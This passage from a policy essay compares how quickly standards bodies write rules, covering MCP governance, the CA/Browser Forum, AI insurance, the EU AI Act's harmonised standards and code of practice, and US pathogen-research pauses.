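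Website owners and disabled users can publicly argue for a change, and the W3C can argue on their behalf, but none of them can force browser makers to adopt it. WHATWG is independent of politicians but has almost no independence from the industry it serves.

### The Model Context Protocol

AI companies have a similar arrangement for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format through which AI agents use outside tools such as databases and email. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and its competitor OpenAI supported it by March 2025. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) by February 2026. The internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers.

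MCP's specification comes in dated versions. The March 2025 version added an optional way for servers to check whether an agent has permission to use them. This check depended on a registration method that many server developers lacked the expertise to implement, and a study of servers in real use found a flaw in 96.6% of those it tested. The November 2025 version introduced a replacement for that method after eight months, far faster than the IETF usually moves, and another version followed in July 2026. However, the newer specification still accepts the old method as a fallback so that existing servers keep working.

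Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of problem a security debt, because a weakness becomes harder to remove as more people build on it. In April 2026 the firm OX Security reported another weakness. MCP's official software passes the command that starts a local server to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can alter an agent's configuration can run any program. One proposed fix would have let agents launch only verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the configuration is trustworthy and that whoever builds the application must protect it. This division of labour is coherent, but it leaves the work to thousands of developers, some of whom will get it wrong. However, the fix would have stopped every existing server of this type from launching until its author published a conforming description of it. Bucknall and colleagues think that such debts could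 build up as they did on the internet, but they don't claim to have measured one in MCP.

Two lead maintainers have ultimate authority over MCP. They hold the position for life, and only they can propose changes to how the project is governed. Six core maintainers under them make the final technical decisions. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. The donation did not change the lead maintainers' powers.

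Eight companies pay the foundation's highest membership fee: Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board, while the next tier of members shares a single seat. The charter limits the top tier to eight companies, and the same eight have filled it since the launch. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter. MCP's own leaders all work for these eight companies.

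The maintainers say they keep the core group small to preserve a coherent technical vision as the project grows. Anyone can contribute, and good contributors can become ordinary maintainers. The chair of the foundation's board has called the shared seat a sign of inclusive, community-driven governance. Unhappy contributors can copy the open-source project and start a rival, although Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a rival could succeed when its likely backers already support MCP. They don't accuse anyone of abusing these powers, and they accept that a small group might push through security improvements that a larger one would resist. But a project can have a strong leader who is still removable. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, also has a lead maintainer for life, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

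### Why safety rules are harder to agree on

Browser makers agree on formats because each gains when the others use the same one. If Apple and Google gave the same feature different names, website developers would have to write the code for it twice, and many would avoid the feature. Each company might prefer its own name, but both would rather use the other's than have two. Once they agree, neither gains by using a different name, so nobody has to enforce the agreement.

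Suppose instead that two frontier developers agree to spend a month testing each new model for hacking ability before they release it. Both may want the agreement, since a serious attack could damage the whole industry. But each would gain customers if it cut its tests to a week while its competitor kept to the month, and the victims of any attack would mostly be other people. Each also has reason to suspect the other of testing less than it promised. Someone has to check that both companies comply and penalize either one if it doesn't.

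WHATWG's procedures would work badly for such a rule. Its editors follow a "don't write fiction" principle, adding only what browser makers want to build, and they may remove a feature when browser makers lose interest in it. This keeps the HTML standard accurate. An editor who applied the same principle to the hacking test would have to consider deleting it once developers stopped running it. The requirement for two supporters would also let developers block a stricter test by declining to support it. The standards authority that frontier developers are planning would need some protection against both problems.

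Some rules fall in between. The IETF's AI Preferences group was working on a format, but the work stalled because the choice of terms would decide who could use whose content. But developers might quickly agree on a common way to report safety tests, because it would save them all work, even if they could not agree on a pass mark.

The history of web encryption suggests that pressure for stricter rules can come from outside the organizations that have to follow them. Bucknall and colleagues credit encryption's eventual spread to Let's Encrypt, a free and simple source of certificates, to browsers that warned people about unencrypted sites, and to an American requirement that federal websites use encryption by the end of 2016. Most website owners adopted encryption only after others had made it easier to use or harder to avoid.

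### Two classes of voters in the CA/Browser Forum

Browser makers also have strong control over certificates, the small files that help a website prove to a browser that it is the site it claims to be. Certificate issuers check who controls a site before giving it one. Their customers usually prefer less paperwork, so an issuer competing for them might favor loose rules. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of issuers and browser makers, writes the common rules, and browser makers use these as a minimum when deciding which issuers to trust.

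Under the CA/Browser Forum's bylaws, any voting member can propose a ballot if two other members endorse it. Members discuss the ballot for at least seven days before they vote. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the votes cast by certificate issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers. With seven days of voting and a 30-day patent review, a new rule could take effect about six and a half weeks after its proposal.

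In 2025 Apple proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives the reasons. A certificate records what was true on the day of issue and becomes less reliable as websites change hands. Issuers can revoke a bad certificate early, but browsers don't always learn of the revocation. Shorter lifetimes also make it quicker to replace an encryption method that turns out to be weak.

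Discussion of the third and final version opened on 28 January. Members voted from 4 to 11 April, and the rule took effect on 16 May, 108 days after the discussion began. Certificate lifetimes fall more slowly, to 200 days in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Apple's proposal argued that nobody could foresee every effect, so a gradual schedule would give members time to notice problems and change course. The Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained because it thought the last step too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's warning that websites unable to automate their renewals might give up encryption.

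The CA/Browser Forum had rejected shorter certificate lifetimes twice before, in *Ballot 185* (2017) and *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). The votes on those ballots show how much the issuers' position changed.

| Ballot | Issuers: for, against, abstaining | Browser makers: for, against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1, 24, 3 | 2, 2 | Failed |
| 2019 | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0 | Failed |
| 2025 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0 | Passed |

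Under the Forum's rules, certificate issuers and browser makers can each veto a proposal. In 2019 the issuers vetoed a plan to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to about a year, although every browser maker that voted supported it. Yet by early 2025, when Apple's proposal came up for discussion, the limit was already 398 days, close to what the issuers had voted down. According to the 2019 proposal, browsers could enforce the shorter limit technically. A browser only has to reject certificates with longer lifetimes, and a website has no use for a certificate that major browsers reject. Browser makers can therefore impose a shorter limit even if the issuers veto it in the Forum.

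This may explain why issuers stopped opposing shorter certificate lifetimes. An issuer that expects browser makers to act anyway does better to vote yes and bargain over the timetable. Some issuers may also have changed their minds. Sectigo, then called Comodo, voted against shorter lifetimes in 2017 but endorsed the 2025 ballot. In Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum*, its chief executive said the company had long advocated shorter lifetimes.

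The Forum's formal process is quick, but eight years passed between the first of these ballots and the one that succeeded. Browser makers seem to have more power than issuers, who mainly influence the details and the pace. Website owners, who must renew their certificates more often, have no voting class of their own. Still, the Forum suits safety rules better than WHATWG does, because the companies with the most power to refuse a product are mostly not the ones that sell it. A similar body for AI would need someone who could refuse an unsafe model. The large cloud companies could do this, but Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models.

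### Insurers as a check on developers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) hopes that insurers can apply some of this pressure. It links its private standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, to insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers consider which standards a customer has passed an audit against, and possibly refuse to cover customers who have not met certain ones. The paper cites the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

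Insurers normally estimate risks from past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for AI agents, because agents improve so quickly that claims data soon become outdated. They want insurers to set prices partly from current tests of each customer's system. An insurer could also write a new standard into its contracts without waiting for rivals to agree. But a customer with a one-year policy might follow an old version of the standard for most of the year unless the contract required tests during the term.

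Four people who work for AIUC, including Trout, co-wrote the blueprint with people from the insurers QBE and Generali, the insurance broker Aon, universities and research groups, and one person each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers therefore had some say in it, but people with a business interest in insuring AI had more.

An insurer's interests differ from a developer's, because the insurer may have to pay for the damage if a lenient standard lets a faulty agent through. But insurers also compete for customers, and a company that wants its standard to spread has some reason to keep it easy to pass. Many insurers don't yet ask about AI, and most of the risk is in existing policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Nearly half of the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses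 in another survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

Insurers also have less reason to prevent losses they don't cover. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude some losses they can't yet insure, such as those from a failure at one AI provider that hits many customers at once. These losses could be very large because three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. For the worst cases, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI, Trout and colleagues propose special institutions and government support.

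Insurance may also put little pressure on developers to make the hacking test stricter. If a stranger uses a frontier model to break into a hospital, the hospital's insurer may pay for the damage. It can insist that the hospital improve its defences, but it has no contract with the developer through which to require stricter tests. The developer's own insurer would have a reason to require them only if it expected courts to hold the developer liable and its policy covered the claim.

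## Formal AI standards written to a legal deadline

Unlike an insurer, a legislature can demand better tests from a developer it has no contract with. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets duties for companies whose AI systems are used for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, or are part of products such as medical devices. These companies must manage risks, check their training data, arrange human oversight and protect their systems from attack. The Act gives little detail on how to do this and relies on harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to have met the duty it covers.

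Since 1985, the EU has limited its product laws to essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. Before anyone had written the standards for AI, it set the date on which the duties would apply.

A separate chapter of the Act covers frontier models and relies on a code of practice. Independent experts wrote that code in nine months, while the first harmonised standard took more than three years.

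### The route to the Official Journal

The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC) are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which now writes the standards for the Act. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

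The Commission sends a request that lists the articles of the law the standards must support. Experts appointed by the national bodies then write drafts in JTC 21's working groups. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they do not draft or vote.

When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that JTC 21's 17 partner and liaison organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation, can comment too. The national bodies then hold a formal vote. After CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard, the Commission checks it against a list of criteria. For example, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and any tests must be reproducible. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the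 EU's Official Journal, and the presumption applies only after that.

EN 18286 was the first standard for the Act to complete this route. It specifies how a company should set up a quality management system, meaning its written procedures for things like design, testing, data and incident reports. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as not specific to any sector and as part of a broader set of standards that is still under development.

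| Stage of EN 18286 | Date | Days since previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Commission sends its request | 22 May 2023 | – |
| Public enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 892 |
| Formal vote closes | 11 June 2026 | 224 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 | 31 |
| Citation takes effect | 14 October 2026 | 94 |

The first date comes from the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The start of the enquiry comes from the online reference Longterm Wiki, and the end of the vote from iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The last two dates are from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, which identifies the citing act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es'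 *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, and some reports give that day as the date of the citation itself.

The whole process took 1,241 days, or nearly three years and five months. That is about the same as the average for the IETF documents in Huitema's 2018 sample. Almost three-quarters of the time passed before the public enquiry. The later stages took eleven and a half months, compared with about seven at the IETF.

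Some of the early delay arose because the first request went out fourteen months before the Act came into force, so JTC 21 was drafting standards for a proposal that legislators were still changing. The European Commission replaced the request in 2025 to match the final law. EN 18286 took 804 days, counted from the day the Act came into force.

JTC 21 also couldn't simply adopt an existing text. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage AI. The Commission compared it with the Act and found that the two differed fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could cause such harm while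 meeting all its objectives.

Companies can use EN 18286 now, but the duty it supports will not apply to most high-risk systems until December 2027, nearly eighteen months after voting on its text closed. At their recent pace, METR's time horizons would grow about thirtyfold over that period. That growth would matter little for a procedure for recording incidents, but it would probably make a hacking test with a fixed list of tasks useless.

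### Missed deadlines and shortcuts

The Commission's first request set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which later moved to August. JTC 21 missed both deadlines. Smith attributes the delay to the number and complexity of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the difficulty of reaching consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory. The Commission had also requested standards in areas with no established practice to write down.

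Late standards are common in the EU. Until 2025, manufacturers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some of their cybersecurity duties, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of checking their own products. The revision of a cement standard has taken more than a decade, even though cement changes much more slowly than AI.

To catch problems early, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025. They found that the requirements often had the wrong level of detail and that the standards did not fit together well. The review gave the drafters a clearer idea of what the Commission expected, but also more to rewrite six months before the deadline.

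CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the two bodies' technical boards adopted in October 2025. JTC 21 was to form a small group from its active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments. If the national bodies supported a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish it. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

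Experts objected that these measures undermined consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that the working groups would still see every draft, and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. They also said they had consulted the four organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups in standardisation.

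The reply does not fully answer the objection. When a draft skips the formal vote, even serious comments from its enquiry have to wait for the next version of the standard. A consumer group might identify a real flaw and still see the text published and cited. The Commission could refuse to cite it, but that would add to the delay the measures were meant to reduce.

Publishing first and correcting later, as Huston proposed for the IETF, can work if the corrections come quickly. CEN and CENELEC promised that JTC 21 would start work on the next version immediately after publication, but they set no date for finishing it. The experts who have just rushed out six standards would have to revise them.

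EN 18286 is weak evidence of whether the shortcuts save time, because its draft was almost ready for enquiry when the boards acted and it went through a formal vote anyway. It was the first harmonised standard for the Act, and apparently the only one the Commission had cited by early December 2026. JTC 21 is working on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, so most of the work was still outstanding a few weeks before the end of the target quarter.

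### Moving the legal date

The EU then postponed the deadline. On 19 November 2025, five weeks after the emergency measures, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the delay on 8 July 2026. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the duties would have applied.

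The regulation moved the deadline for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products such as medical devices now has until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before. The preamble attributes the delay to the late standards and to governments that had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the law. The original deadline might therefore have been postponed even if the standards had been finished on time.

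Amending the law took less than eight months from proposal to adoption. Parliament and Council agreed on new dates faster than JTC 21 could agree on technical text, but the last-minute change left companies unsure for months which date to prepare for.

The postponement was reasonable for companies that had waited for standards in good faith, but it also rewarded anyone who preferred no rules. A system that is lawfully on the market before the new date can stay there without meeting the requirements unless its design changes significantly. Every month of delay lets companies release more systems under this exemption. Nobody has shown that participants stalled on purpose, but a company that hoped for a delay had little reason to help JTC 21 work faster.

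The Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the harmonised standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It added that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The power to write specifications could be useful even if the Commission rarely used it, just as browser makers' ability to act alone seems to have persuaded certificate issuers to agree. But JTC 21's members had no similar reason to compromise if they expected the Commission to wait.

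### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. It had to identify their employers without the standards bodies' help. According to *Big Tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, its requests for a list of participants went unanswered. The bodies' code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

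The European Commission (2025) wrote to the group that month, acknowledging that industry still supplied most participants and calling this a functional feature of standards. However, its later reply to the Ombudsman cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

The two counts may be compatible. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, and the survey may have counted some of the same people as "independents". Consultants are hard to classify because they may work for clients they don't have to name. The survey also depended on who chose to answer, and its results are on a platform closed to outsiders. Neither count shows who attended regularly or whose wording the committee accepted.

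The leadership is somewhat more balanced, and large technology companies did not write EN 18286 unopposed. Small Business Standards, one of the four EU-funded organisations, leads the working group that wrote it. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

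But they could afford to take part much more easily. The EU gives Small Business Standards about €1.65 million a year, ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. This money covers European standards on every subject, so only part of it goes to AI. ECOS mostly just monitors JTC 21. The Commission's evaluation found that the length of the process and the cost of taking part were among the main obstacles for such organisations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has proposed a publicly funded hub to support civil society's experts.

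A quicker process would therefore help poorer participants, who could follow a standard more easily for one year than for three. The October measures may not have this effect, because they save time by moving drafting into a small group. Organisations without a seat in that group see the text only when it is nearly finished.

The imbalance matters more because JTC 21's work involves value judgements, such as how much risk to people's rights is acceptable in a hiring system. Engineers have no special authority on that question. The European consumer organisation BEUC recommended in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that EU law should stop standards bodies from defining ethical values or fundamental rights.

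### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and to require consultants to name their clients. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission replied that those rules would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, including the companies that build AI systems. It also said it had no list of affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission argued that releasing the working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards.

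The first argument does not justify keeping affiliations secret, because a committee could publish its members' employers without excluding any of them. The IETF has never required its authors to be disinterested, yet McQuistin and colleagues were able to identify the employers of four-fifths of them from its public records. The commercial argument is a stronger reason to withhold drafts, since people might not pay for a standard if they could read a nearly identical draft for free, but it hardly applies to a list of names.

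CEN and CENELEC pointed out that they had done more than usual to inform the public about this committee, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) edits the newsletter, which must also follow the secrecy rules. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body.

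The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026. Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, was working to involve civil society, and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

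The fourteen-month inquiry ended six weeks after the Commission cited EN 18286. The inquiry's suggestions can still affect the later standards, but the Commission doesn't have to follow them. A more lasting change could come from a new law on European standardisation, which the Commission has proposed to replace the 2012 law (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

JTC 21 is more independent of politicians than a government agency is, but less so than the IETF. The Commission decides which standards to request and whether to cite them, but it may not rewrite their technical content. JTC 21 is less independent of industry than of politicians, though its secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell by how much.

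### A code of practice in nine months

The Act provides for a code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment.

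The process opened on 30 September 2024. The chairs published three drafts, in mid-November, December and March 2025, and took comments on each. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties for these models began to apply. The process took 283 days, less than a quarter of the time EN 18286 took.

The main difference was who had the final say over the wording. JTC 21's drafters need consensus and then the support of national bodies, whereas the code's chairs read the comments and decided for themselves. A developer could argue that a requirement was unworkable but couldn't delay the text by continuing to object.

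The chairs still needed companies to sign, because the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. A much stricter code might have lost more signatories. Signing also brings a weaker legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. Companies can rely on the code to show compliance, but the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that it gives no presumption of conformity. Developers therefore had less reason to fight over each sentence than they would over a harmonised standard.

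The code also leaves some of the hardest decisions to developers. They must define levels of risk and say which they would accept, but they choose the thresholds. In the hacking example, a developer would have to test its model and explain the pass mark it had chosen. Leaving out thresholds made the code easier to agree on and kept it from going out of date as models improved. It also means the code fails Just Security's test, because a regulator can judge a developer only against thresholds that the developer chose.

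Some provisions needed explaining later. The code's eighth commitment requires a developer to say who is responsible for overseeing risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that it works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, fifteen months after the code, interprets this commitment and offers a checklist. Leaving the explanation until later allowed the chairs to finish sooner, but developers had to work without it in the meantime.

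The code also drew complaints about industry influence. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl reported that model developers had been invited to special workshops with the chairs, while most civil society participants had far fewer chances to speak. The chairs had good reason to talk to developers, who knew how the models were built and would have to carry out the commitments. But even independent authors can depend on the companies for information. Equal access to meetings would help the other participants but would not remove that dependence.

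The code provides for a review at least every two years, so the first would be due by mid-2027. In October 2026 the eighth commitment still had its original three measures, so the Commission had clarified that part without revising it. The code can be reviewed earlier, and because independent chairs wrote it in nine months, it should be quicker to revise than a harmonised standard. Nobody has yet tested this, and the thirteen experts appointed to write the code were not appointed to maintain it.

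### International standards and NIST's zero drafts

EN 18286 was not unusually slow for a formal standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. ISO then reviews each standard at least every five years. National delegations comment and vote at several stages, much as they do in CEN.

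The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to shorten the start of the process. In 2025 it launched a pilot project on "zero drafts". NIST gathers ideas from the public, writes a full preliminary text and offers it to a standards body, whose committee can change it like any other proposal. The committee doesn't have to write the first draft itself, and people who can't commit to years of meetings can contribute before the committee begins work.

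A good first draft might have removed a large part of the 892 days before the public enquiry on EN 18286. It would not have shortened the remaining 349 days unless it also led to fewer objections. But a first draft may not save that much time, since the TLS 1.3 working group had one at the start and still spent 1,400 days on the standard.

NIST's first publications in the project were outlines, one on documenting AI models and their data and another on testing AI systems. Any resulting standard still has to go through a committee, so it is too early to know how much time the method saves. Even if it saves none, it could make the starting text more independent of developers, because a public agency, rather than a company that can afford to write drafts, would choose the first wording. The text would also be less independent of the government that runs the agency.

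## Pauses and case-by-case review: the record of pathogen research

In some biological research, American scientists and officials have paused the riskiest experiments before anyone had agreed on the rules, whereas standards bodies usually let an activity continue while they write rules for it. After the pause, a committee writes provisional rules, reviewers judge proposed projects one at a time, and the authorities loosen or tighten the rules as they learn from those cases. Scientists first used this method in the 1970s, and the US government has returned to it twice since 2014.

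### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA. On 26 July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until the dangers, which they described as potential rather than demonstrated, had been assessed. They could not enforce the request, but researchers seem to have respected it. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. NIH did so 73 days later, creating what became known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC).

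About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Nearly all were scientists, with a few lawyers and some journalists. The organisers drafted a statement overnight and presented it on the last morning, and few participants dissented. The statement ended the general pause and called for stricter laboratory precautions where the suspected risk was higher, though it kept a few experiments off limits. The RAC met the next day and advised NIH to use the statement until the committee had written something more detailed. NIH therefore had a provisional rule 217 days after the letter.

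The detailed version took much longer. Biologists protested that a draft from July 1975 was too lax, and the committee rewrote it that December. NIH's director held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on 23 June, 698 days after the letter and 482 days after Asilomar.

The first guidelines were cautious because nobody had much evidence about the risks. NIH relaxed them as experiments went ahead without the feared accidents. The first major revision took effect on 2 January 1979, two and a half years after the original, and others followed from 1980. Within a few years most experiments were exempt or needed only local approval. In 1982 the RAC considered making the guidelines voluntary but kept them binding.

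The pause came after more than a year of discussion. Scientists talked about the danger at a conference in June 1973, and *Science* published a first letter about it that September, ten months before Berg's. So although a pause can start the day someone announces it, people first have to be worried enough to call one.

### Amending the guidelines without a new law

NIH could revise its guidelines without asking Congress because they bind through its grants. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. NIH (2026) describes the guidelines as a "term and condition of award" for institutions it supports, and an institution that breaks them can lose its funding. In 1981, the California physician Martin Cline lost NIH grants after trying a genetic treatment on patients abroad without approval.

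To change the guidelines under the 1978 revision, NIH published a proposal, invited comments and sought the RAC's advice. The director could then approve the change only after finding that it presented no significant risk to health or the environment. Scientists could also ask to do a particular experiment that the guidelines prohibited. These requests gave the committee concrete cases to examine, and after it had approved enough similar ones, it could propose a general exemption.

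Most projects never reached the RAC. Each institution had to set up its own biosafety committee, which knew the laboratories and could review routine work quickly. Institutions must still register these committees with NIH and report serious accidents within 30 days, or immediately in some cases. Since June 2025 they have also had to publish their committees' meeting minutes, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

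The early RAC consisted almost entirely of scientists, and critics objected that researchers were judging the safety of their own field. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged the committee to 25 members and reserved about a third of the seats for people with other expertise, such as law, ethics or public health. The revised guidelines also required every local committee to have at least two members from outside the institution. These changes came more than two years after the first guidelines. Had NIH waited to assemble a more representative committee, both the provisional rules and any public check on them would probably have come later.

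NIH has amended the guidelines many times since then, but it is finding the whole framework much harder to replace. It announced a rewrite on 9 September 2025 and held six regional listening sessions. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presented a draft on 19 August 2026, 344 days after the announcement. The draft would cover research with all biohazards, not only modified DNA, and would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version. The 1976 guidelines, as amended, remain in force until then. Even if NIH had published the final version the day after comments closed in October, it would not have taken effect until April 2027, more than nineteen months after the work began.

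### The board that changed its mind about two flu papers

The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 to advise it on research that could both help and harm people. The board has no power to stop an experiment or a publication. Its best-known case began in late 2011, when two NIH-funded teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*.

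The board unanimously recommended that the journals omit the details that would let others repeat the work. The government passed on this advice on 20 December 2011. A month later the leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on similar experiments. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full.

On 30 March, 101 days after the first recommendation became public, the board reversed itself. Its members had read revised versions of both papers and heard new information, some of it in a classified briefing. They voted 18 to 0 for full publication of the Wisconsin paper and 12 to 6 for the Dutch one. Michael Osterholm, who voted against the Dutch paper, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had designed the meeting to produce that result.

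The board may have reversed itself because of evidence or because of pressure, and the split vote is consistent with either. The episode shows that case-by-case review can be quick, since the board completed two rounds on a difficult question within a few months. But the teams had already finished the experiments, so the board could decide only who would read about them. A reviewer who wants to prevent dangerous work has to see the proposal before it is funded. The government published a policy for this kind of early review on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting.

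The researchers had promised to pause for 60 days. They extended the pause to 369 days, ending it on 23 January 2013, because governments needed the time to decide on what terms the work could resume.

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

Accidents at American government laboratories in the summer of 2014 revived the argument. On 17 October that year, the White House stopped new federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. People often call such work gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless biology. NIH halted 21 projects under the first, hurried definition and later exempted ten of them, about half of which concerned MERS.

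NSABB delivered its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance for new review procedures in January 2017. The health department, NIH's parent, adopted its framework on 19 December 2017. NIH lifted the pause the same day, 1,159 days after it began.

Under the framework, the agency considering a grant first asked whether it could reasonably anticipate that the project would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, roughly a germ that someone had made more dangerous and that might spread widely. If so, and if the project had passed ordinary scientific review, the agency sent it to a group of officials from across the health department. They judged it against eight criteria, such as whether a safer method could answer the same question, and gave the agency a recommendation. The definition excluded work on vaccines and on monitoring natural outbreaks.

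By early 2023 the group had reviewed only three projects in five years. Perhaps few scientists proposed such work, or they redesigned their experiments to avoid review. But the agencies may also have failed to refer projects that should have been reviewed, and two audits published in January 2023 gave some reason to suspect this.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the health department had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Two officials could disagree about whether to refer the same proposal without either breaking the rules. GAO recommended that the department write such a standard and tell the public more about who reviewed projects and how.

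The health department's inspector general examined NIH's grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed money to a laboratory in Wuhan. NIH had decided that the work did not meet the definition, so it did not refer it for outside review. Instead, NIH added a special reporting condition, but it gave EcoHealth little guidance on how to comply and did not follow up effectively when a progress report arrived almost two years late. The inspector general did not conclude that the work had caused the pandemic. The audit shows how much depended on NIH's first judgement, because outsiders reviewed only the projects that NIH referred.

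### Two replacements, one after the other

NSABB approved reforms on 27 January 2023. It wanted the definition to cover work that could make any pathogen dangerous enough to cause a pandemic, even one that initially posed little threat. It also wanted to remove the blanket exemptions for vaccine research and outbreak monitoring and merge the separate policies developed since 2012.

The White House adopted much of this in a policy published 465 days later, on 6 May 2024. Institutions had a year to prepare. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) reports that NIH issued its instructions on 10 January 2025, less than four months before the policy took effect on 6 May.

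On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it. The order also paused funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. The original policy had taken more than two years to get from recommendation to its planned start date.

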